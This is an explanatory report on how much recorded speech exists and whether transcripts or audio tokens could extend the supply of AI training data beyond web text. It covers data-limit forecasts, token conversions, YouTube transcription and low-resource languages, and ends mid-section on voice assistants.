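# How much recorded speech exists, and whether audio can extend AI training data

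## The text data limit and how recorded speech is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text that people have written and put online. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and an English token averages about 0.8 words. Each generation of models has trained on more tokens than the last, but the web holds a limited number. Recorded speech could supplement them. People talk far more than they write, and podcasts, lectures, broadcasts and online videos preserve some of that talk. To judge whether it could help, we need to know how short of text developers are and how to convert hours of speech into tokens.

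### Why larger models need more text

The demand for text follows from a rule of thumb about how to spend computing power. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and a developer with a fixed computing budget can buy either more parameters or more training text. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the best results come from raising both together, at around 20 tokens for every parameter. Training takes roughly 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the best number of tokens D for a budget of C operations is

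D = √(20 × C / 6)

Data therefore grows with the square root of computing power, so a hundred times the computation calls for ten times the text. In *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, the research group Epoch AI expects the largest training runs of 2030 to use about 1,000 times the computation of those of 2025. By the square-root rule, they would need about 32 times as many tokens.

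In practice, developers train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. A small model trained beyond that ratio costs less to run than a large one trained at it, and a company with many users pays the running cost repeatedly. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than 200 per parameter. Researchers call this overtraining, and it makes any shortage of text arrive sooner.

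### The 2024 forecasts

The standard estimate of how much text exists comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, also from Epoch AI. They started with the indexed web, the pages that search engines list, and used Google's index as a stand-in. They put that index at about 250 billion pages, with 7,000 bytes of plain text on the average page and 4 bytes to a token. These central values give about 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that accounted for the uncertainty in each number gave a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Most of that spread comes from uncertainty about how many pages Google lists.

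Villalobos and colleagues adjust this raw stock for quality and repetition to estimate an effective stock. Much of the web is junk, and they judged from filtering experiments that developers can use between 10% and 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without hurting the model. Developers can also train a model on good text more than once, but each pass helps less, and the paper caps the benefit at five times the original data. If a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens is usable and three passes triple its value, the result is close to the published estimate of about 300 trillion tokens, which has a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

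Villalobos and colleagues estimated demand by extrapolating the growth of training sets. The largest known sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Four more years at that pace gives about 330 trillion. The full model, which also allows for limits on computing power, gives 2028 as the median year for a training set to match the effective stock, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. Some press accounts, including Fortune (2025), give the range as 2028 to 2032. Overtraining would use up the stock sooner. Villalobos and colleagues expected full use by 2027 with five times the usual ratio of tokens to parameters, and by 2025 with a hundred times the ratio.

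These estimates are uncertain. In a 2022 paper, the same group projected that high-quality text would run out by 2024. The group revised that estimate because later work showed that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than books and scientific papers, and that repeating data does less harm than people had assumed.

The growth rate of training sets affects when the limit arrives more than the size of the stock does, and this applies to any added source of data, including speech. If training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, doubling the supply of text postpones the limit by less than ten months. Villalobos and colleagues made a similar estimate for private messages and closed social media platforms. Adding them could bring the total to 3,000 trillion tokens, several times the indexed web, and would delay the limit by about a year and a half.

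### The limit at the end of 2026

The forecast period has now begun. Leading developers mostly keep the size of their training sets secret, so outsiders cannot check directly whether anyone has reached the limit. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) describes the most advanced models as overtrained by up to a hundred times. The 2024 forecast projected that overtraining by that much would use up the text by 2025. If the paper's description is right, some developers may already have reached the limit.

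If a shortage of text were binding, progress in pretraining should stall. Developers track that progress with log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, they give the model text it has never seen, take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next, and average the results. Lower values are better. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own record of this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The figures, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce major results in mathematics. This means the typical (geometric mean) probability assigned to the correct next token rose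 from 37% to 47%.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The multiple depends on how one draws the lines, and METR's range is four to ten, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), a Swedish news report.

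Before the drop, OpenAI's pretraining had barely improved for almost three years, between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes this to OpenAI failing to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixing the problem and applying two years of accumulated research at once. Someone looking at the curve in late 2025 could easily have concluded instead that OpenAI had run out of text, but Anthropic had the same public web to draw on, and its record fits gw's explanation better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in December, and Techkoll reports METR's reading that the loss kept falling through the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

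This evidence is limited because OpenAI measured its loss on a small sample of its own computer code. Synthetic data, meaning text that models write for other models to learn from, also works best for code, because a program can run the code and check whether it is right. Villalobos and colleagues made that point in 2024 and doubted whether the success would carry over to ordinary prose, where answers are harder to check. OpenAI's result therefore shows that pretraining has not stalled for code, but it is weaker evidence about other writing and about recorded speech, which contains almost no code.

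Pretraining is also not the only way to improve a model. Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successes, produces its own training data. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, with roughly equal pretraining loss. They scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is a large part of why Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that human-written text might run out by 2030 while data as a whole would not.

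Training has also become more efficient. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the start-up Magic reports matching DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading Chinese open model, with about a fiftieth of the computation. This is a saving in computation, not text, but if both models had the same ratio of tokens to parameters, the square-root rule would imply a sevenfold saving in tokens, equivalent to more than two years of growth in training sets.

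The best reason to think that human text still matters comes from Patel and Han, who trained small models with every combination of yearly model designs and yearly public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs. They warn that the result may not hold for large models, which can absorb messier text. They also note that filtering a fixed web can improve data only to a point, and they did not test whether synthetic data can extend the gains.

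A shortage of public human text does not appear to be holding back AI progress in December 2026. Developers have found enough ways around it that the 2024 dates are now a better guide to when one source will run out than to when models will stop improving. Demand for data remains, though. New AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, and nobody has published good evidence on how far synthetic prose can extend the supply of text. A large new body of human language would still be useful, if one exists.

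### Turning hours of speech into tokens

Paying people to write more is an impractical way to overcome the text data limit. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words in a year, and that their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars. People speak almost four times as fast as that, and most speech is unpaid.

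A language model can take in a recording in two forms. The simpler one is a transcript, which a speech recognition program produces and the model processes like any other text. A transcript token is a text token from such a transcript. Transcript tokens preserve the words, along with any recognition errors, but lose nearly everything else in the recording, such as tone of voice, hesitation, accent and background noise.

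The conversion from hours is short. Take 150 words a minute as a round figure for continuous English talk:

- 150 words × 60 minutes = 9,000 words an hour
- 9,000 words ÷ 0.8 words per token = 11,250 transcript tokens an hour

That is about three tokens a second. A slow lecturer speaking at 120 words a minute produces 9,000 tokens an hour, and a fast podcaster at 180 produces 13,500, so speaking rate changes the estimate by about a fifth in either direction. Other languages need their own figures because speaking speed and the number of words per token vary between languages.

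The share of the recording that contains speech matters more, because the yield per hour is proportional to it. A video may open with music, a football broadcast has long stretches of crowd noise, and someone filming a repair may say nothing for minutes. The figure of 150 words a minute already includes the brief pauses between sentences, so they should not be counted again. The shares below are illustrations, not measurements.

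| Share of the recording that is speech | Transcript tokens per hour | Hours needed for 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11,250 | 89 million |
| 75% | 8,440 | 119 million |
| 50% | 5,625 | 178 million |
| 25% | 2,810 | 356 million |

At the full rate, Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens correspond to 1.3 billion hours of talk, and the indexed web's 510 trillion tokens to about 45 billion hours. The effective stock of 300 trillion tokens already accounts for filtering and repeated passes, so comparing it with raw hours of speech requires either making the same adjustments to the speech or removing them from the text figure.

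The second form is the audio token, which a neural codec produces. The codec is a trained compressor for sound with three parts. An encoder turns each short slice of the recording, a fraction of a second long, into a list of numbers. A quantiser finds the closest match to that list in a fixed table of typical sounds, and the position of the match in the table is the audio token. Many codecs repeat this step on whatever the first match missed, which gives several tokens per slice. A decoder turns the tokens back into sound. Engineers train all three parts together so that the output resembles the original recording. A language model can learn to predict audio tokens just as it predicts text, and since the tokens record the voice as well as the words, it can also learn to speak.

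Audio tokens are a misleading measure of supply because the same speech produces many more of them than transcript tokens. A codec that produces 25 tokens a second, a modest rate, turns an hour of speech into 90,000 audio tokens, eight times the transcript count. Most of the extra tokens describe how the hour sounded, and their number doesn't measure how much a language model gains from them. If the codec runs at a fixed rate, an hour recorded in an empty room also produces 90,000 audio tokens, even though its transcript is blank.

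## The view that audio would extend the data supply only modestly

The most developed case that audio would add little is in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI's study of whether electricity, chips, data or communication delays between chips would stop training runs from growing this decade. It estimates that the internet holds 500 billion to 1 trillion seconds (139 to 278 million hours) of public audio, excluding sound that duplicates other data. At a generous conversion rate, that is 50 to 100 trillion tokens. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, so audio would increase the supply by 10% to 20%. The estimate excludes private recordings such as voice messages and assumes that copyright would not remove much of the total.

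Growing demand would quickly use up the increase. If training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, 10% more data postpones the text data limit by about six weeks, and 20% more by about eleven. The delays are slightly shorter at 2.7-fold, the growth rate in Epoch AI's 2025 report. According to Willison (2026), Thinking Machines Lab trained its model Inkling on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. All the audio in the estimate would fill only one or two training sets of that size.

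These percentages compare raw audio with raw text, and they stay the same if filtering and repeated training passes affect both alike. Audio would count for more only if a model learned more from an audio token than from a text token. Epoch AI cites experiments in which models trained on both speech and text did better than models trained on only one, but it found too little research to conclude that training on both would help language models in general.

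### From seconds to tokens

Most of the seconds come from podcasts, at about 350 billion, and the 100 million songs on Spotify add another 24 billion. Even the low end of the range is above their total of 374 billion, so it includes some allowance for audio that Epoch AI did not list.

To convert seconds into tokens, it used the bit rate of neural codecs, the best of which store sound in fewer than 1,500 bits a second. A typical text tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, has a vocabulary of 65,536 entries, and it takes 16 bits to pick out one of them. Dividing gives a rate in units the size of a text token:

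1,500 bits per second ÷ 16 bits per token ≈ 94 tokens per second

Rounding up to 100 and multiplying by the number of seconds gives 50 to 100 trillion tokens.

This is closer to an upper bound than to a central estimate. A codec running at 25 tokens a second would turn the same recordings into 12.5 to 25 trillion tokens. The report also counts only 22 tokens per second of video, less than a quarter of its figure for sound, but that ratio reflects only the choice of compressors. Transcripts of the whole stock, at about three tokens a second, would come to only 1.5 to 3 trillion tokens.

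Epoch AI did consider transcription, but its worked example contains an arithmetic error. A footnote supposes that someone transcribes the 30 million podcasts recorded in the previous year, at 10 minutes each and 3 tokens a second, and arrives at 2.7 billion tokens. The inputs give 20 times as much:

30 million podcasts × 600 seconds × 3 tokens per second = 54 billion tokens

The published result would be right if each podcast lasted 30 seconds. Even ten minutes looks short, since another footnote in the report uses an average of 40 minutes, which would yield 216 billion tokens from the year's podcasts. The error does not change the conclusion, because even 216 billion tokens is about 0.04% of the text on the indexed web, and the estimate of 50 to 100 trillion tokens does not depend on the faulty figure.

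### Audio's share of all non-text data

In the summary of the same report, Epoch AI writes that images, video and audio could plausibly triple the data available for training. Nearly all of that increase comes from visual data rather than audio.

The report counts about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, and assigns 22 tokens to each image or second of video. This figure is based on an image compressor that represents an image as 32 codes of 11 bits each, which take up as much space as 22 text tokens. The total is 440 trillion tokens, which the report gives as roughly 400 trillion.

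Adding 500 trillion tokens of text and 50 to 100 trillion of audio to the images and video brings the supply to about 1,000 trillion, double the text alone. The report's claims that the supply would triple and that images and video would allow training runs ten times larger both go beyond its central figures. By the square-root rule, a run ten times larger needs about three times the data, and doubling the data allows a run only four times larger. However, the conversion rate is very uncertain. Epoch AI gives a range of 2 to 290 tokens for each image or second of video, which is wide enough to allow either a doubling or a tripling.

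The report's main forecast is that between 400 trillion and 20,000 trillion effective tokens will be available by 2030. The simulation behind it uses stocks of text, images and video, but not audio. In 2025, Epoch AI suggested that images, video and audio together might raise the public stock tenfold or more. It added that nobody knows how to equate such data with text, and that the data would have to improve valuable abilities by a matching amount. Images and video could account for all of the higher multiple, so it is not evidence that more speech exists.

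### Whether the picture makes the sound redundant

The audio estimate leaves out the largest body of recorded sound, the soundtracks of videos. *Dialing for Videos* (McGrady, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) estimated the number of videos on YouTube from a random sample. Epoch AI multiplied an updated count of about 14 billion videos by an average length of 615 seconds to get 8.6 trillion seconds, and estimated about 10 trillion seconds for the whole internet. That is 10 to 20 times the amount of audio it counted. Epoch AI explained in a footnote that it excluded soundtracks because a video and its sound probably overlap a great deal, but it did not test this.

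If the supply is measured in audio tokens, the result depends on how many tokens are assumed per second of audio. At 100 tokens a second, the soundtracks would come to 1,000 trillion tokens, twice as many as the text of the indexed web.

Some experiments support the assumption. In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026), researchers blocked a model's access to either the picture or the sound while it described a clip. Without the sound, its descriptions of the scene got no worse. Without the picture, they got only about 10% worse, because the model worked out much of the scene from the sound. When the model described the sound instead, blocking the picture again made its descriptions about 10% worse, which suggests that it had been inferring sounds from what it saw. In *MVEB* (2026), a benchmark of video models, adding the soundtrack raised the scores of 14 models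 by an average of 1.6 points where the correct answers drew on both sound and picture, and lowered them by 4.6 points where the answers came from the picture alone.

But these tests mostly ask what is happening in a clip, which is usually clear from a picture. In *Do Modern Video-LLMs Need to Listen?*, Kim and Seo (2025) audited ten video benchmarks and found that a single still frame was enough to answer about 76% of the questions in AVQA, a test of audio-visual understanding. Adding audio clearly improved results on tasks that depended on following speech.

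How-to videos allow a more direct test, which should favour redundancy because the speakers are describing what their hands are doing. Han, Xie and Zisserman (2022), in *Temporal Alignment Networks for Long-term Video*, annotated 80 of them, 10 hours in all. Only 30% of the spoken sentences matched anything visible in the video, and only 15% matched what was on screen at that moment. In the unmatched sentences, people chatted, greeted the audience, described how the food tasted or explained what an action would lead to. *HowTo100M* (2019), which introduced the collection the 80 videos came from, applied a looser test to 400 short clips and found that 51% showed at least one object or action the speaker mentioned.

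Speech can add information even when it matches the picture. A shot of someone stirring a pan doesn't include the advice to keep the heat low, and a language model learns from that sentence. In other kinds of video, the picture may be even less related to the speech. *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (2023) reports that nearly 30% of the sampled videos classified by hand were about video games. Some had no narration, but many showed friends playing together with their microphones on, and nobody could reconstruct their conversation from footage of the game. The main exceptions are slides, subtitles and other on-screen text, which can repeat the spoken words.

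The assumption is therefore wrong for speech, such as a lecture, though reasonable for other sounds, such as a dog barking. Correcting it for speech changes the total less than one might expect, because speech contains few words per second. Even if someone talked through all 10 trillion seconds of video, the transcripts would contain about 30 trillion tokens, equal to 6% of the indexed web.

The true figure must be lower, since many videos contain only music or background noise. Educating Silicon's *how much llm training data is there in the limit* (2024), a blog post that estimates all the text in the world, assumes that a quarter of YouTube videos contain useful speech. On that basis, YouTube transcripts would come to 7 trillion tokens. Adding TikTok, podcasts, radio and television brings the total to about 13 trillion. That is nearly as much text as Meta used for Llama 3, but it is less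 than 3% of the indexed web and would postpone the text data limit by about a week and a half.

### The earlier estimate for video

Villalobos and colleagues had already reached a similar conclusion by a different method. In Appendix D of their 2024 paper, they checked whether images and video could prevent a data shortage. An image contains at least as much information as about 3 text tokens, and the programs that prepare images for models often use hundreds of tokens per image. The team chose a middle value of 30 and counted each second of video as a separate image. People upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, which is about 1 trillion seconds a year, or 10 trillion over ten years. Because YouTube accounts for 7% of internet traffic, the team divided that total by 0.07 to estimate all the video online.

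The published results are about 100 trillion tokens for YouTube and 1,350 trillion for all video. Neither follows from the stated rate. Ten trillion seconds at 30 tokens each is 300 trillion tokens, three times the published figure for YouTube. Both results fit a rate of 10 tokens a second instead. Ten years of uploads at exactly 500 hours a minute is 9.46 trillion seconds, and

9.46 trillion seconds × 10 tokens per second ÷ 0.07 ≈ 1,350 trillion tokens

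So either the text should give a rate of 10, or the total should be about 4,050 trillion.

Adding 1,350 trillion tokens from video as a whole to the 510 trillion on the indexed web would postpone the text data limit by about a year and a half, while adding 4,050 trillion would postpone it by two and a half years. The paper's conclusion that video would not prevent a shortage still holds, because demand grows fast enough to use up even the larger amount, but that amount would delay the shortage longer than the paper suggests.

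The slip does not affect the estimate for speech, because Villalobos and colleagues set a separate limit on it. In a footnote, they acknowledge that nearly all the useful information in a video may be in the spoken words. They conclude that speech carries at most 4 to 5 tokens a second, because people speak at 100 to 160 words a minute. That limit is higher than necessary, since even 160 words a minute is only 3.3 tokens a second at 0.8 words per token.

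Dividing by 0.07 affects the speech estimate more than either arithmetic slip, because it multiplies YouTube's total by 14. The table shows the total with and without that step.

| Tokens counted per second of video | YouTube only (9.46 trillion seconds) | All video, scaled by traffic (135 trillion seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 30, the rate stated in Appendix D | 284 trillion | 4,050 trillion |
| 10, the rate that fits the published totals | 95 trillion | 1,350 trillion |
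| 5, the limit for speech, if someone talks throughout | 47 trillion | 676 trillion |
| 3, with speech in a quarter of the time | 7 trillion | 101 trillion |

Epoch AI used the same 7% in its 2024 report to argue the opposite, that video elsewhere cannot add much because YouTube already carries so much of the traffic. Traffic is weak evidence for either claim because it reflects how often people watch videos, and one popular clip can generate more traffic than a million obscure ones. YouTube probably holds less than half of all online video. Educating Silicon estimates that people have posted about 250 billion videos to TikTok, at 35 to 40 seconds each, which alone would equal YouTube's total running time.

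Even multiplied by 14, the audio would extend the data supply only modestly if speech fills about a quarter of the time. The transcripts would then total about 100 trillion tokens, a fifth of the indexed web, and would postpone the limit by about eleven weeks.

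## The view that recorded speech is a large unused source of text

Supporters of transcription are more hopeful about the same recordings. Most speech is never written down, such as when a mechanic explains a repair, a lecturer answers a question that the slides don't cover, or two engineers argue on a podcast about why a design failed. Speech recognition can now turn recordings of such talk into text at little cost, and the text can go straight into a language model's training set. On this view, a developer who runs short of web pages can transcribe more video.

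Transcript accuracy depends on the language. Speech recognition works well for clear English, but *ufakzeka-kulak* (2026), which describes a new Turkish speech recogniser, reports that a recent version of Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recognition model, had a word error rate of 16% on Turkish clips. This rate counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words in the correct transcript. Keeping only the clips that passed an agreement check cut the rate to 12% but discarded a quarter of the clips.

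### An estimate of 30 trillion words

One informal estimate takes a reported upload rate of 50 hours of video to YouTube every minute, assumes that it held for 15 years, and arrives at about 200 billion minutes of video. At 150 words a minute, that is 30 trillion words, or 37.5 trillion transcript tokens. But the stated upload rate gives a much smaller total:

50 hours × 525,600 minutes a year × 15 years ≈ 394 million hours ≈ 24 billion minutes

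A rate of 500 hours a minute gives 237 billion minutes. The usual figure for YouTube's uploads is also 500, so the 50 is probably a mistake and the total is roughly what the author intended.

The total is still too high. Uploads were well below 500 hours a minute in YouTube's early years, and the estimate based on random sampling is about 143 billion minutes. More importantly, the calculation treats every minute of video as continuous speech. If speech fills a quarter of the time, 200 billion minutes would yield only 9.4 trillion tokens.

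A second informal estimate is stricter. It assumes an average upload rate of 250 hours a minute, which gives about 2 billion hours over 15 years. It also assumes that only 5% of those hours are public and good enough to use, a guess that affects the result more than anything else in the calculation. That leaves about 1.1 trillion tokens at 0.8 words per token.

Whether these amounts are large depends on the comparison. Even 37.5 trillion tokens is only 7% of the indexed web, but it is two and a half times the text that Meta used for Llama 3. The comparison with Llama 3 is more useful for a developer who has already used the best web pages and doesn't want the rest. But it supports using speech only if transcripts are better training material than the pages developers discard, and neither estimate measures that.

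### The cost of transcribing a billion hours

The computing is cheap. In an early test, Whisper transcribed 1,000 hours of audio for about $20 on a rented NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip from 2020. At that price,

1 billion hours ÷ 1,000 × $20 = $20 million

If the chip rents for $1 to $2 an hour, $20 buys 10 to 20 hours of computing, so Whisper transcribed audio at 50 to 100 times playback speed. At that rate, 10,000 such chips would transcribe a billion hours of audio in six to twelve weeks.

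Newer recognisers are much faster. NVIDIA lists a speed of about 3,380 times real time for Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2, an English model released in 2025. At that speed, a billion hours would take about 296,000 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $600,000 at $2 per chip-hour. NVIDIA measured the speed on benchmark clips in large batches, and the model would process long, noisy videos more slowly. Even at a tenth of the speed, the cost would be about $6 million.

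Transcribing speech by hand at the same scale would be too expensive. *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages* (Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal, 2025) puts the price of professional English transcription in the United States at $90 to $180 per hour of audio. A billion hours would therefore cost $90 billion to $180 billion.

Obtaining the recordings is the harder part. At 64 kilobits a second, a modest sound quality, a billion hours takes up about 29 petabytes (29 million gigabytes). The companies that host the recordings also have little reason to let a competitor copy them.

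### OpenAI's million hours of YouTube

The best-known attempt to turn recorded speech into training text became public in April 2024. *How Tech Giants Cut Corners to Harvest Data for AI* (Metz, 2024), a New York Times investigation, reported that by late 2021 OpenAI had used up the reputable English text it could find online and needed more for its next model. According to a summary by the Ukrainian technology site ITC.ua, the company had already trained on chess-move databases, computer code from GitHub, and school assignments from the study site Quizlet. Staff then discussed transcribing podcasts, audiobooks and YouTube videos.

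OpenAI developed Whisper and used it to transcribe YouTube videos. Engadget's *OpenAI and Google reportedly used transcriptions of YouTube videos* reports that OpenAI transcribed more than one million hours, all to train GPT-4. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped collect the videos. Techzine's *OpenAI trained GPT-4 on millions of hours of YouTube audio* reports that Google, which owns YouTube, did not object because it was training its own models on YouTube. OpenAI's right to use the videos is disputed. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Transcribed 1 Million Hours of YouTube Videos to Train GPT-4* notes that YouTube's chief executive had just told an interviewer that such use would be a "clear violation" of the site's policies.

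A million hours sounds like a great deal, but if people talk throughout, it comes to

1 million hours × 11,250 tokens an hour ≈ 11 billion tokens

The Times story, as quoted in Digital Scholarship's *How Tech Giants Cut Corners to Harvest Data for A.I*, put the text used to train leading chatbots at up to three trillion words, or 3.75 trillion tokens. The transcripts, at 11 billion tokens, would make up 0.3% of that and less than 0.1% of Llama 3's training set. The addition would have looked bigger to OpenAI in 2021, since 11 billion tokens is almost 4% of the roughly 300 billion used to train GPT-3, its previous major model.

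OpenAI probably wanted conversational text more than it wanted volume. A photo caption in the Times story describes the tool's purpose as collecting such text, which is scarce on the web compared with articles and product pages. Transcription would also have been cheap, since a million hours costs $20,000 at $20 per thousand hours.

OpenAI took one million hours of YouTube, about 0.04% of the site's running time. That small share is the most useful figure for the claim that speech is an unused source. After OpenAI's use of YouTube was reported, researchers who study the site called an archive of its transcripts an "extraordinary dataset" for text models in The Conversation. Google is in the best position to build such an archive, but how much of the material it has already used is not public.

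### Transcripts in open training sets

Groups that publish their training data give a clearer picture. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) describes a plan to find openly licensed YouTube videos and transcribe them with Whisper, because its transcripts are better than YouTube's automatic captions. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues did this on a large scale for a collection of openly licensed text, described in *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025). They hand-picked more than 2,000 channels that publish original videos with plenty of speech, and transcribed 1.1 million videos totaling over 470,000 hours.

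The transcripts came to 21.5 gigabytes, or about 5.4 billion tokens at 4 bytes per token. That is 11,400 tokens an hour, almost exactly the rate for continuous English speech, although a random sample of YouTube would yield far fewer tokens an hour. Filtering reduced the total to 4.7 billion tokens.

The YouTube transcripts made up 0.47% of the trillion-token training mixture that Kandpal and colleagues assembled. The team used the transcripts only once, but repeated the sources it rated most highly up to six times, including Wikipedia, scientific papers and the question-and-answer site StackExchange. It also used the UK Hansard, the edited record of debates in Parliament, six times. Hansard is about half the size of the YouTube transcripts, but it contributed three times as many tokens. Speech can evidently make valued training text, but here the team gave more weight to prepared argument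 cleaned up by human editors than to machine transcripts of videos.

Much of what people say is small talk or repeats things that someone has written down better elsewhere, which weakens the argument that people say much that they never write down. *MOSS-Speech* (2025), which describes a model trained on podcasts and their machine transcripts, refers to the "low knowledge density" of natural speech. To compensate, the model's developers used a speech synthesiser to turn high-quality text into audio. A model that already writes fluent English may also gain little from more everyday English, and speech recognisers tend to get unfamiliar technical terms wrong, which are often the part worth learning. Experiments are needed to measure how much these problems reduce the value of an hour of speech.

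### Languages with more speech than text

The argument is much stronger for languages in which people have recorded far more than they have written. A developer who wants a model to write good Hausa cannot make up for missing Hausa text by adding more English. Data Science for Social Impact's *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026) reports that only 0.057% of the pages in Common Crawl, a free web archive that many developers start from, are in an African language. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, and the archive recognises 28 of them.

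Radio is an obvious source of more speech, since stations broadcast every day to people who may not be able to read. Doumbouya, Einstein and Piech (2021), in *Using Radio Archives for Low-Resource Speech Recognition*, collected 142 hours from six stations in Guinea, in French and more than ten local languages. They took random 30-second clips amounting to about a fifth of each archive file, so the full files held around 700 hours. Even if all 700 hours were talk, they would contain only about 8 million tokens at the English rate. The team trained a speech model on the recordings and did not try to transcribe them.

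Other broadcasters have begun to open their archives. Radio and television stations in Mali shared theirs for *Kunnafonidilaw ka Cadeau* (2025), a dataset of spoken Bambara, the country's most widely used language. *Hindi News Broadcast*, on the Indian government's data platform AIKosh, offers news bulletins and educational programmes from the public broadcaster for transcription. BharatGen, an Indian project that builds language models, sends staff to ask local radio stations and publishers for material, according to Business Standard's *India's AI will look quite interesting, says BharatGen executives*.

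The largest African speech collections are less useful as a source of text than their size suggests. *AfriVoices-KE* (2026) lists 1,800 hours of Igbo, Hausa and Yoruba in a collection called NaijaVoices, and 1,183 hours of Kinyarwanda from the volunteer project Common Voice. Diarra and colleagues explain that people in both projects read existing sentences aloud. The recordings can help train speech recognisers, but transcribing them would only recover the original sentences.

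Adjovi, Olufemi and colleagues (2026), in *From Speech to Text Corpora*, tested whether unscripted recordings could make up for the shortage of text in Hausa, which has over 80 million speakers, and Fongbe, which has about 2.2 million, mostly in Benin. They catalogued 236 hours of speech from 1,553 YouTube videos and transcribed 45 hours of it. For Fongbe they trained their own recogniser on less than six hours of speech, and it got only 9.5% of words wrong on sentences read aloud.

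The recogniser did much worse on YouTube. Native speakers rated transcripts of 50 segments in each language from 0 to 100. The Fongbe transcripts averaged 36.5, and only a fifth reached 60, the threshold for acceptable. Hausa averaged 57.4, and three-fifths were acceptable. Fongbe is a tonal language, so a wrong accent mark can change a word's meaning, and the recogniser gave such mistakes high confidence scores. Its average confidence was higher than the Hausa model's. A developer who filtered transcripts by these scores would therefore keep many bad ones.

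Correcting the transcripts by hand is slow. Diarra and colleagues had ten people correct machine transcripts of Bambara, and each hour of audio took 30 hours when they worked under supervision and 36 when they worked at home. A professional needs 3 to 6 hours to transcribe an hour of English from scratch. The Bambara transcribers all had university degrees, but Malian schools teach in French, and most of the team had been studying written Bambara for less than three years. The project had recorded 612 hours of speech. Correcting all of it would take the ten transcribers more than a year and produce about 7 million tokens.

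The languages that most need text from speech are often the hardest to transcribe, because they have few transcripts to train a recogniser on and few fluent writers to correct its output. Hindi is in a better position. *IndicLLMSuite* (2024) describes a training collection for 22 Indian languages that includes transcripts of 80,000 hours of Hindi YouTube videos. Speech supplied 869 million Hindi tokens, about 7% of the Hindi text in the human-checked part of the collection. In Odia and Punjabi, which have tens of millions of speakers each, it supplied half a million tokens or fewer. In Santali, a smaller language, speech supplied about three times as many tokens as the web, but only 200,000 in total, equivalent to about 18 hours of English talk.

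Across the whole collection, speech provided 1.2 billion of 251 billion tokens, or less than 0.5%. Machine translation, mostly from English, provided 163 billion. Translation has remained popular. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) presents a new collection for the same number of languages that consists entirely of translated English web pages. Translation easily produces a lot of text, but a translated page contains only the information in the English original. A farming programme on local radio may cover crops, prices and customs that no English page mentions, in the words that local people use. For these languages, a few million tokens of good transcripts could be more useful than their share of the total suggests, though none of these projects measured that.

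Transcription also requires a way to write the language down. According to Diarra and colleagues, only about 3,000 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have an established writing system. *Breaking the Barriers of Text-Hungry and Audio-Deficient AI* (Tembine, Bamia and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should stop treating languages without one as poor in data, because many have rich archives of recorded speech. It proposes training models to go directly from sound to sound, without producing text.

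## The view that audio matters for voice models, not as a substitute for text

A third view is that companies collect speech because they want models that can listen and talk, which would require recordings even if written text were unlimited. Epoch AI made this point in the same 2024 study in which it predicted that audio would add little to the data supply. It expected developers to scale up training on sound and images because the resulting models would be valuable in themselves. Its examples for speech were better voice assistants, live translation and customer service.

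On this view, any effect on the text data limit is a by-product of building voice models. *MiMo-Audio* (2025), for example, describes a voice model from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi. To select good recordings, Xiaomi transcribes them and scores the transcripts for qualities such as knowledge density and logical reasoning. It could also train a text model on the best transcripts. But even if people talked throughout its more than 100 million hours of recordings, the transcripts would total only about 1.1 trillion tokens, or 0.2% of the indexed web.

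### What a transcript leaves out

Voice assistants have traditionally chained three programs. A speech recogniser transcribes the user's words, a language model writes a reply, and a synthesiser reads the reply aloud. The language model works only from the transcript, so it can miss that the user was joking or upset.

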